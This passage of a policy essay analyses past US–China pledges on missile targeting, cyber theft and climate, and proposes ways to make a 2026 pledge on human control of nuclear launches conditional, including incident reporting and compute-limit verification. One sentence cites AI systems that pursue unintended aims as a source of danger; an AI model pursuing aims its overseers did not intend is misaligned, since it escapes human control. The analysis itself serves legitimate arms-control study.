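Neither the United States nor China could inspect the other's guidance systems. Diamond's *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda* reports that critics considered detargeting agreements largely symbolic because crews could retarget the missiles in minutes. The United States and Russia had already made similar announcements, and Erlanger reports that both admitted detargeting would barely slow a nuclear exchange. Storing warheads separately from missiles would have slowed an exchange much more.

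Later leaders repeated the pledge. In the White House's *Joint Statement by the United States of America* (2009), Barack Obama and Hu Jintao "reaffirmed their commitment made on 27 June 1998". In a five-power statement that the White House published in January 2022, the governments went further and said that none of their nuclear weapons were targeted at each other or at any other state. Neither country appears to have withdrawn the pledge, even after the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and several changes of leader. This is weak evidence that either country complied, because a government gains little by withdrawing a promise that requires almost nothing of it and that nobody can check.

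The pledge on human control, like the 1998 pledge on missile targeting, concerns how a state operates its nuclear weapons rather than how many it has. A government could break either pledge by changing software that outsiders cannot see. The 1998 pledge is more precise because a missile either is or isn't set to coordinates in the other country, whereas neither government has defined human control.

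But human control matters more in a crisis than where missiles are aimed. The 1998 pledge would hardly restrain a president who had decided to attack China, because retargeting the missiles would take only minutes. The Lima sentence concerns whether a person makes that decision. Removing people from the decision would probably also take longer than retargeting a missile, at least if the government tested the new system first.

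### The pledge on trade secrets, 2015

The Obama administration put pressure on China before the 2015 pledge. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers for commercial cyber espionage, and in April 2015 Obama authorized sanctions for serious cyberattacks, including the theft of trade secrets. Fortune (2015), citing The Washington Post, reported that by the end of August his administration was debating sanctions on Chinese companies and individuals. Xi was due in Washington a month later for his first state visit.

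On 16 September Obama called the alleged theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. By then Xi's envoy Meng Jianzhu, the head of China's domestic security commission, had held all-night talks with American officials. A second report in Fortune (2015) described "substantial agreement" on several cyber issues and said the administration had apparently put the sanctions on hold. One official said this was to avoid casting a shadow over Xi's visit.

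The two governments published separate lists of outcomes. In the central clause of the White House list, quoted by Conventus Law (2015), they pledge that neither will "conduct or knowingly support" cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The list published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has a matching clause. This mirrored declaration is firmer than the Lima statement, which affirmed a need, because it commits the governments not to do something.

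Because of the clause on intent, the pledge did not cover ordinary espionage. In the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama mentioned the commercial purpose when he described the pledge, but Xi, speaking through an interpreter, did not. Xi's spoken version would therefore also have prohibited stealing a company's designs for military use. Neither government had to change anything by its own account, since Obama said the United States did not spy for commercial gain and Xi said China strongly opposed the theft of commercial secrets. American officials still expected China to change its behaviour.

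The governments also agreed to hold ministerial talks twice a year, and the Chinese list names the departments that would take part. The two sides would review how quickly and well each answered requests for help with malicious cyber activity, and set up a hotline for problems with those requests. The first round took place that December and produced guidelines for the requests, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments 2015*. These arrangements were much more detailed than the published plans for an AI incident channel in 2026.

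Neither text set a penalty for a breach. Obama told reporters that the question was whether actions would follow the words, and that he could still impose sanctions for past or future thefts.

### FireEye's count of intrusions

Nine months later, the American security company FireEye tried to answer that question in *Redline Drawn* (2016), which examined 72 groups it suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese state interests. Since early 2013, FireEye had identified 262 successful intrusions, 182 of them at American organizations. According to the legal site Lawfare, the company's chart shows 60 to 70 active intrusions a month in 2014 and fewer than 10 since autumn 2015. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that China appeared to be keeping its pledge.

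FireEye was more cautious and dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Intrusions fell further before Xi's visit, possibly because China wanted to avoid bad publicity. FireEye attributed the overall change to Xi's military reforms and anti-corruption campaign, public exposure of Chinese hacking, and American pressure. The decline began at about the time of the indictments, so American pressure may have mattered more than the pledge. But Xi was also reorganizing the armed forces in those years, which could also explain the timing.

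The chart covers 262 intrusions over 40 months, an average of fewer than seven a month, so monthly totals of 60 or more must include the same intrusion in every month it remained active. The totals could fall because companies removed old intruders, even if hackers kept attacking at the same rate.

FireEye's total also included intrusions that the pledge did not cover. Some of the victims were public bodies, and FireEye often could not determine the purpose of an intrusion. Between August 2015 and March 2016, for example, one group collected data about navigational software at an American technology company. That data could help a Chinese manufacturer or the Chinese navy, but only theft for the manufacturer's benefit would clearly violate the pledge. FireEye was also unsure how far the government directed each group, since Chinese hackers included contractors and criminals as well as soldiers.

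The evidence was still far better than any evidence about nuclear command. Companies could detect intruders in their own networks, and FireEye could publish its findings without access to a Chinese military base. FireEye reported that 13 groups had broken into corporate networks since the pledge. Intelligence officials quietly agreed that Chinese commercial attacks had declined, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*.

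### American charges and Chinese denials

In October 2017, during Trump's first term, the two governments said they would continue to implement the 2015 agreement. A year later Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits, though he accepted that the number of attacks had fallen sharply since 2015.

In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two Chinese men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, over a hacking campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer systems. It alleged they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security, and American officials said the campaign violated the 2015 commitment. China's foreign ministry accused the United States of fabricating the allegations. Its spokeswoman, Hua Chunying, said China had never taken part in or supported the theft of trade secrets, and accused American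 agencies of hacking foreign governments and companies.

The two men have not been tried, so no court has tested the evidence against them. The United States also had a reason to publicize the case, since it was in a trade dispute with China over technology. But Britain, Australia and other American allies blamed the same group, which makes it harder to dismiss the charges as a bargaining tactic. The evidence of continued theft is strong, but it is harder to prove that China's government knowingly supported the theft to benefit companies, which is what the pledge prohibits.

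### Two climate targets, 2014

On 12 November 2014, Obama and Xi issued a joint announcement on climate change in Beijing. The United States intended to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 26 to 28 per cent below 2005 levels by 2025. China intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030, or earlier if possible, and non-fossil sources to provide about 20 per cent of its energy by 2030. Unlike at Lima, the two countries made different promises in a single text, and neither target depended on the other country meeting its own.

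The two governments had made a vaguer pledge in November 2009, before the UN climate conference in Copenhagen. In a joint statement, they resolved to take "significant mitigation actions" but gave no figures, and they envisaged emission targets only for developed countries. The conference ended without a new treaty. By 2014 both governments had offered figures, and China had accepted that its emissions would eventually have to stop growing.

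The 2014 announcement contributed to the negotiations that produced the Paris Agreement in December 2015. Both governments submitted their targets to the UN that year. The negotiators also adopted a phrase from the announcement about applying countries' differing responsibilities "in the light of different national circumstances", which helped them avoid a rigid division between rich and poor countries. Obama argued in September 2015 that the announcement had encouraged other countries to act. He had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because other governments had long cited American and Chinese inaction as a reason to wait.

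Obama and Xi formally brought their countries into the Paris Agreement together in Hangzhou on 3 September 2016, the day of the meeting covered in Xinhua's *Chinese Outcome List of the Meeting Between the Chinese and U.S. Presidents* (2016). To enter into force, the agreement needed countries responsible for 55 per cent of global emissions to join, and these two accounted for about 38 per cent. It entered into force two months later. Countries are legally required to submit targets and report on their progress, but meeting the targets is only a political commitment.

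Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. He complained that China could increase its emissions for another 13 years, as China's pledge allowed. The withdrawal took effect in November 2020, the United States rejoined under Biden three months later, and Trump withdrew it again in January 2026.

China strengthened its pledge in 2020, as the American exit approached. Xi promised that emissions would peak before 2030 instead of around 2030 and that China would reach carbon neutrality before 2060. He also raised the 2030 target for non-fossil energy to about 25 per cent. By 2024 China had almost reached its original 20 per cent target, while American emissions were only about a fifth below their 2005 level.

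China's promise therefore matched the American one but was not reciprocal, at least in the sense that it continued after the United States withdrew. China had its own reasons to continue, including air pollution, dependence on imported oil and a large clean-energy industry. Its target was also lenient enough to let emissions keep growing for years. China might have promised deeper cuts if the United States had stayed, but the published targets do not show this.

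### Complaints about reliability

Chinese officials cite climate policy as evidence that an American promise may last only as long as a president's term. When Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement in 2021, the foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian compared the United States to a truant returning to class. Zhang Haibin of Peking University and colleagues, in *U.S. withdrawal from the Paris Agreement* (2017), warned that the first withdrawal set a bad precedent for international cooperation. They still recommended that China aim for the upper end of its own targets and keep the United States engaged, rather than withdraw in response.

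In a 1982 joint communiqué, the United States said it intended to gradually reduce its arms sales to Taiwan. Chinese officials regard the continuing sales as a broken promise, while American officials reply that the reduction always depended on China pursuing a peaceful settlement. At the 1998 news conference where he announced detargeting, Jiang asked the United States to respect the communiqués and its other commitments on Taiwan. China expressed the same hope in the 2009 joint statement.

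The United States also said in that statement that it welcomed a strong and prosperous China. Three years later, the Chinese scholar Wang Jisi, writing with the American Kenneth Lieberthal in *Addressing U.S.-China Strategic Distrust* (2012), described a widespread belief in Beijing that Washington would try to constrain China's rise. If Chinese officials believed that, an American statement of goodwill would do little to reassure them.

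American officials say China has not fully kept some of its pledges. In 1994, China promised to follow international guidelines on missile exports, and the United States lifted sanctions in return. According to Diamond, American officials later acknowledged that China had stopped selling complete ground-to-ground missiles but said it still sold components and technology, notably to Pakistan and Iran. Xi also said at the 2015 news conference that China did not intend to militarize the disputed Nansha (Spratly) Islands. American officials say China broke this assurance by installing missiles there, while China says the installations are necessary for defence.

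Chinese critics often complain about policies that the United States openly changed after an election, whereas American critics more often accuse China of hiding a breach or reading its promise narrowly. For a pledge about nuclear command, the American complaint is harder to resolve because the other government may never discover a secret breach.

### Pressure, evidence and wider negotiations

| Pledge | Pressure beforehand | Evidence of compliance | Wider negotiation | What became of it |
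|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear targeting, 1998 | No comparable threat | None that outsiders could check | None that made it binding | Leaders repeated it; compliance unknown |
| Climate targets, 2014 | No threat of sanctions | Emissions and energy statistics | Paris Agreement | China kept and strengthened its target; the United States left twice |
| Trade secrets, 2015 | Indictments and threatened sanctions | Intrusions that victims could detect, but unclear motives | UN discussions of cyber norms | Fewer intrusions, then American charges of breach |

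The threat of sanctions may explain why China accepted the cyber pledge when it did, but such pressure isn't necessary for an agreement, since China accepted detargeting and a climate target without a comparable threat. The pressure also didn't secure lasting compliance. It was probably most useful just before Xi's visit, when sanctions could have spoiled the summit.

Evidence about compliance with the cyber pledge gave grounds for dispute but did not settle it. The 1998 pledge has caused less argument, probably because neither government has evidence that the other broke it. A lack of complaints about the Lima sentence would likewise not show whether the two governments were complying with it.

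The Paris negotiations made the climate targets matter to other governments, so when the United States withdrew, China still had obligations to the other parties and a reputation with them to protect. The cyber pledge had less international support because the UN discussions produced voluntary norms and had no system for reviewing each country's conduct.

Three cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most, and China's interests alone explain much of the climate record. The Lima sentence most resembles the 1998 pledge, because neither followed a known threat of sanctions and outsiders cannot verify either one. The United States also opposed the General Assembly resolution that might have led to a wider negotiation to which the sentence could contribute.

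## What would turn matched statements into conditional obligations

To turn the Lima sentence into a conditional obligation, negotiators would have to settle five things that matching sentences leave open.

The two governments would have to define the conduct covered precisely enough for an engineer to know whether a launch system complies. They would need a trigger, meaning the event that creates a duty or releases a government from it, and a way for each side to observe whether that event has happened. They would also have to agree on how the injured government may respond, and on how both would resume their duties after a breach ended or an accusation proved false.

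Trade bargains often contain all five. According to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026), Beijing has linked larger purchases of American farm goods to reciprocal tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods. Officials can count soybean shipments and look up tariff rates. China can hold back its purchases if Washington does not cut its tariffs, and start buying once the cuts take effect. The Lima sentence has only a rough version of the first of the five, since it names a kind of conduct without defining it.

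### Specific and diffuse reciprocity

The political scientist Robert Keohane distinguished two kinds of reciprocity in *Reciprocity in International Relations* (1986). In specific reciprocity, particular states exchange things of equal value in a set order, and each knows what it owes. In diffuse reciprocity, a state follows generally accepted standards and trusts that others will do the same over time, without keeping an exact account. China's link between farm purchases and tariffs is an example of specific reciprocity. Britain and the United States rely mostly on diffuse reciprocity when they share intelligence, since neither asks for a matching report for each one it shares.

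Keohane warned that partners can exploit a state that relies on diffuse reciprocity, and that specific reciprocity can turn into a feud, with each retaliation prompting another.

The Lima sentence involves diffuse reciprocity at most, which poorly suits two governments that distrust each other. A conditional obligation would make the exchange specific, but the two governments would then have to agree on what counts as equal value. American officials could argue that they have already published a detailed policy on nuclear command and that China should publish one in return. Chinese officials could reply that disclosure is riskier for China, because its smaller arsenal would be easier to destroy in a surprise attack.

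In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to begin reciprocal concessions without a contract. One side would announce a small conciliatory step, invite a reply, and carry out the step on schedule whether or not the other side had promised to reply. The step should be easy to check and leave the state able to defend itself if its rival took advantage. If the rival replied in kind, the next step could be larger. Bush's nuclear initiatives of 1991 followed much the same pattern.

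Washington could announce which steps of a launch its human-control policy covers and invite Beijing to do the same. It has already published most of this as a statement of its own policy, but without the invitation. Osgood thought the invitation mattered because a rival may otherwise miss the gesture or explain it away. His plan would not create an obligation, since either side could stop at any point, but it could produce an exchange that a later text could make binding.

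### When mutual restraint can last

Suppose two states choose repeatedly between restraint and cheating. In each round, a state that cheats alone gets a payoff of 5 and its rival gets 0. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both cheat. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both would cheat if they played only once. When they play repeatedly, each can make its restraint conditional by holding back until the other cheats, then cheating in every later round.

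Whether this works depends on how much each state cares about the future. Let *w* be the value now of a payoff of 1 in the next round, so that the same payoff one round later is worth *w*². Lasting restraint is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *w*). Cheating brings 5 at once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Restraint is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − *w*) + *w*, which is true when *w* is 0.5 or more.

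This calculation assumes that the rival notices cheating after one round. If it goes unnoticed for four rounds, the cheater gets 5 in each of them. The condition becomes *w*⁴ ≥ 0.5, so *w* must be at least 0.84.

| Rounds of cheating before the rival notices | Lowest weight at which restraint pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
| Rival never notices | None |

The weight a government gives the next round depends on both its patience and how likely the arrangement is to survive. If the arrangement has a one-in-five chance of ending each round for an unrelated reason, such as an election, even a perfectly patient government can't give the next round a weight above 0.8. That government would keep a pledge that its rival could check every round, but not one that it could break undetected for four rounds.

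A change in launch software could stay hidden for years. If each round lasts a year, a government with a weight *w* of 0.9 would keep its word when it expected cheating to be discovered after four years, but not after ten. Even unreliable detection helps. If cheating has a chance *q* of being discovered each year, keeping its word is the better choice for a government whose *w* is at least 1/(1 + *q*). A one-in-ten chance, perhaps from a whistleblower or a foreign spy, requires a weight of 0.91, and a one-in-two chance requires 0.67.

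These payoffs are a better fit for a pledge to keep slow human checks on AI warnings than for a pledge about the final launch decision, where the temptation to cheat is probably smaller.

The threat to punish cheating may also not be credible. In the example, a state that discovers cheating cheats in return, because a payoff of 1 is better than 0. But if China found that the United States had automated its launch decisions, automating its own would expose China to an accidental war, so the United States might not believe that China would do it. A useful response has to harm the offender without leaving the state that carries it out worse off than if it had done nothing.

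Under permanent punishment, a single false alarm would also end restraint for good. If one round in twenty produced a false alarm, this would happen after 20 rounds on average, even if nobody had cheated. If both states instead suspended restraint for two rounds after a breach and then resumed it, this would deter cheating that the rival notices at once, provided that *w* is at least 0.62. A one-round suspension would be too short for any *w* below 1. Temporary suspension therefore requires somewhat more patience than permanent punishment, but it allows the arrangement to survive an error.

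The argument assumes that the two states will keep dealing with each other. Patell and Guest point out that states usually hold each other to account through repeated dealings, which works only if the injured state can still act later. A country with a decisive and lasting lead in AI would not have to fear a later response, so conditional restraint is least reliable if one side expects to win the AI race outright.

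### Suspension for breach under Article 60

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a response to a breach even when the treaty itself does not specify one. Under Article 60, if one party to a bilateral treaty commits a material breach, the other may end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. A breach is material if the party repudiates the treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. In a treaty on human control, deploying a fully automatic launch system would clearly qualify, while sending a required notice two days late probably would not.

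Under Article 65, the injured state must notify the other party and wait at least three months before it stops complying, except in cases of special urgency. If the other party objects, the two must seek a peaceful settlement. While the treaty is suspended, Article 72 forbids either party from obstructing its resumption.

The International Court of Justice applied these rules strictly in the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case (1997). In May 1992, Hungary gave notice that it was ending a treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams on the Danube, partly because Czechoslovakia was constructing works to divert the river. The court held that Czechoslovakia broke the treaty only when it diverted the water that October, so Hungary had acted too early. By the same reasoning, if the United States discovered that China was developing automatic launch software but had not deployed it, suspending the treaty could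 itself be unlawful. To avoid this, negotiators would have to ban testing and development as well.

The Lima sentence is very probably not a treaty, so Article 60 would not apply to it. Two governments can still write a suspension clause into a political text. They would lose little by using one instead of a treaty, since a court is unlikely to judge a dispute between them under either.

The article also has an exception, which bars a state from citing a breach to suspend provisions that protect people in treaties of a humanitarian character, such as the rules on treating prisoners. A treaty on nuclear command would probably not count as humanitarian, but the same reasoning applies. Some duties protect everyone, and releasing a second government from them after the first has broken them makes matters worse.

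### The human control pledge in four stages

The two governments could add the missing parts to the Lima sentence gradually. The wording in the table is illustrative.

| Stage | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Shared definition | A person must decide on each use of nuclear weapons in light of the actual situation, and must be free to refuse. No system may launch without that decision. |
| Exchanged descriptions | Each government will describe to the other in writing the policy by which it applies this definition. |
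| Notice of changes | Each government will give 90 days' notice before changing who takes part in the decision, how they confirm it or how software advises them. |
| Suspension | If one government breaches the pledge, the other may suspend its descriptions and notices after 60 days of consultation, until the breach ends. Both will keep human control in the meantime. |

Chinese scholars have already called for a definition. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" is, so that they cannot use identical language to justify different levels of machine autonomy (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*). With the wording above, an automatic retaliation system would be a breach even if a leader had switched it on in person. Each government would reveal its position on such hard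 cases, but would not have to disclose anything about its forces. Nuclear planners in both countries might object to giving up an option they may want later. Siddiqui and colleagues found that an American risk framework and Chinese documents mean largely the same thing by transparency towards users, which is some evidence that the two countries can define terms alike, though that subject is much less sensitive than nuclear command.

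If the governments exchanged descriptions, each could compare the other's with its own intelligence. The descriptions would have to cover who may order a launch, whether that authority passes to others if the leader dies, and what software does in between. The United States has published part of this. China's armed forces would probably object more strongly, because a description of the succession would help an attacker decide whom to kill first. Members of Congress might object if China answered a detailed American paper with a page of general principles. The governments could limit both problems by describing policies and leaving out locations, names and technical designs.

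Requiring notice of changes would make a breach easier to prove. It is hard to prove that an officer no longer has real control over a launch, but a spy or defector could show that a government had introduced a new system without announcing it. Failing to give notice would be a breach whatever the system did. Commanders who want to adopt AI quickly would object to the 90-day notice period, and intelligence agencies would worry because a series of notices would reveal the timing and direction of their government's modernization. The requirement would also need a threshold, since governments can't report every software update.

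One side's duties would depend on the other's conduct only in the last stage, and even then only the duty to share information would be conditional. An alternative clause could also release a government from its duty to keep humans in control of its weapons if the other side broke that commitment. This would be a stronger threat, but carrying it out would leave both governments with automated arsenals instead of just one.

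The suspension clause would give the governments a known consequence for a breach and an agreed way to return. To use it, a government would have to reveal some evidence for its accusation, which might expose a secret source. American senators might reasonably object that the United States could suspend only paperwork, since losing a few notices would hardly deter a government that was willing to automate its launch decisions in secret. Most of the value therefore probably lies in the descriptions and notices, which would help each side detect a change even if the governments never agreed on the final stage.

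### A duty to report AI incidents

Of the current US–China texts on AI, the incident channel announced in September 2026 comes closest to a conditional obligation, though it doesn't yet contain one. If the governments added a duty to notify, an incident would trigger it, rather than the rival's restraint. If an American AI agent damaged a Chinese network, Washington would have to report it even if Beijing had failed to report an incident a month earlier. Such a duty is easier to accept because neither side has to judge the other's compliance before meeting its own obligation.

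The usual model is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. They exchange short messages in fixed formats around the clock, mostly to carry out arms control agreements. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended them to cyber incidents, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, argues that fixed formats could push officials to think through technical and organizational questions in advance. Al-Sayed also sees a basic limit, because governments used the centers to report their own actions, which they knew about, whereas private companies develop the most advanced AI.

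The domestic reporting rules that Paul Triolo says each country needs first would therefore do more than improve efficiency. Without them, a government that promised to report every serious incident it knew of could comply by not finding out about incidents. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, note that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, and that bills to require this have stalled in Congress. The main federal agency that tests AI has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

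China has more authority over its companies but divides it among the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the state planning commission and others. Lee and Hedlin add that many of the most technically experienced people work in private research institutes, which can't demand access to a company's models or inspect its records. They want China to coordinate these bodies and the United States to make testing of the most advanced models mandatory.

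A duty to notify would have to come with a duty to answer. According to Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, calls on the hotline between Washington and Beijing went unanswered after the embassy bombing of 1999 and the aircraft collision of 2001. The separate telephone link between the defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, so it would be useless during a fast cyberattack. Baptista and Chen cite the scholar Carla Freeman, who explains that Chinese officials do not want to communicate until their top leaders have decided how to respond, which can take days. The governments could reduce this problem by authorizing technical staff to send a standard message and acknowledge receipt without political approval.

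### What current proposals would add

Sullivan wants the two governments to build on Lima through sustained, senior-level diplomacy, but he does not propose a specific obligation. He thinks AI will need more innovative approaches than nuclear arms control did, partly because the same model can advance research or help cause lethal harm, and partly because some of the danger comes from terrorists and from AI systems that pursue unintended aims, not from either state. He notes that nuclear arms control took years to devise and decades to maintain.

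Other proposals each address one missing part. The Carnegie Endowment suggests starting with how to test models for extreme risks, and reports that a Shanghai laboratory's evaluations gave results similar to those of the American company Anthropic, according to one of its founders. Shared tests would give both governments a common way to observe what a model can do. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends a standing forum, drawing on an existing arrangement between the two countries' militaries on safety at sea. It finds that US–China dialogues last when meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both sides see some value in attending.

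Melanie Sisson's proposal may suit a conditional obligation better than the Lima sentence does. According to Baptista and Chen, she argues that only humans should have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Such an attack leaves traces in the victim's networks, whereas a country that removed people from its own launch procedures would leave no trace abroad. The victim might still struggle to tell whether a person had ordered the attack. A ban on all such attacks would avoid that question, but neither government is likely to give them up entirely. Neither has publicly endorsed Sisson's proposal or Jiang's.

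Besides costly signals, Patell and Guest discuss "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten its rivals' survival later. Such a guarantee would not depend on China's conduct. It would reassure China more than a conditional promise, but the United States could not withdraw it in response to a Chinese breach.

The most complete proposal concerns the development of AI in general. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) describes an agreement led by the United States and China to halt progress towards superintelligence, in the usual sense of AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. (The Trump administration uses the word differently.) The paper also outlines stages for building up to the full agreement. Scher, Abecassis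 and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that regards such systems as a threat to human survival.

The draft would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring above 10²². The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so training a new model with that much computation would be illegal. To detect violations, governments would track AI chips and keep any group equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s in monitored facilities. Responses to a violation would range from sanctions to disrupting the offender's project. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist.

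Some restraint, such as the halt, has to be conditional. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A government does not give up a lead by keeping a person in charge of nuclear weapons, so it can promise to do that without waiting for its rival.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) studied how each country could check what the other's data centres were doing. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras right away if governments let them in. Most other methods, including chips that report their own location and processors that limit what a chip can do, need years of research. These methods work because training an advanced model takes thousands of specialized chips. A program that authorizes a missile launch could run on an ordinary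 computer, so counting chips would not find it. Interviews and whistleblower protections would be more useful for a pledge on human control, and Scher and Thiergart expect them to work for many kinds of claims.

### Objections and replies

Many Americans would object that any binding agreement gives away the country's lead. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would do this, and that inspections might also leak secrets. They reply that racing is more dangerous, which will persuade only readers who share their view of the risk. Kyle Chan told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

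The objection is much weaker against the four stages above, because describing who orders a nuclear launch does not slow down an AI company. Patell and Guest also answer the more general complaint that reassuring a rival is a concession. They argue that the United States would be reassuring its rival for its own benefit, to make a preventive attack less likely, and that during the Cold War it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability even though this reduced its ability to win a war.

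Chinese suspicion of transparency is harder to address. A state with fewer weapons depends more on secrecy to protect them, and Beijing regards many American technology controls as attempts to preserve American dominance. Washington could make disclosure easier by going first, as Osgood advised, and by asking China to disclose policies before technical details. Baptista and Chen report that China has made its foreign ministry's arms control department formally responsible for AI. China therefore has officials whose job includes such talks, while responsibility in Washington is spread over several agencies. But there is no sign that China wants to disclose more about nuclear command, and it might not reciprocate if Washington offered to go first.

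Conditions might also give each side an excuse to leave. In December 2018 the United States declared Russia in material breach of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles over a new cruise missile that Russia said was permitted. The United States suspended its own obligations two months later, Russia did the same, and the treaty ended in August 2019. The breach gave a legal reason for leaving to some American officials who already wanted to leave because China had never joined and was building missiles of the banned type.

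But governments also abandon arrangements that have no conditions. War on the Rocks notes that in 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a voluntary European arrangement. ChinaTalk's *how trump and xi can do ai safety* reports that China suspended talks on military affairs, law enforcement and climate change after US House speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. The United States had not broken any rule of those talks.

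A written condition could make such exits slightly more awkward by listing the acceptable reasons for suspension. These would not include a visit to Taiwan or the American chip restrictions of November 2026, over which China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. A required consultation period would also give both governments time to reconsider. A government determined to leave could still do so, but it would have to admit that its reason was unrelated to the pledge.

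This reply works only if the condition is clear. If the governments added a suspension clause to the Lima sentence as it stands, either could claim that the other's latest warning system had ended "human control", and the other could not use the text to disprove it. They would need to agree on what "human control" means before agreeing on a right to suspend.
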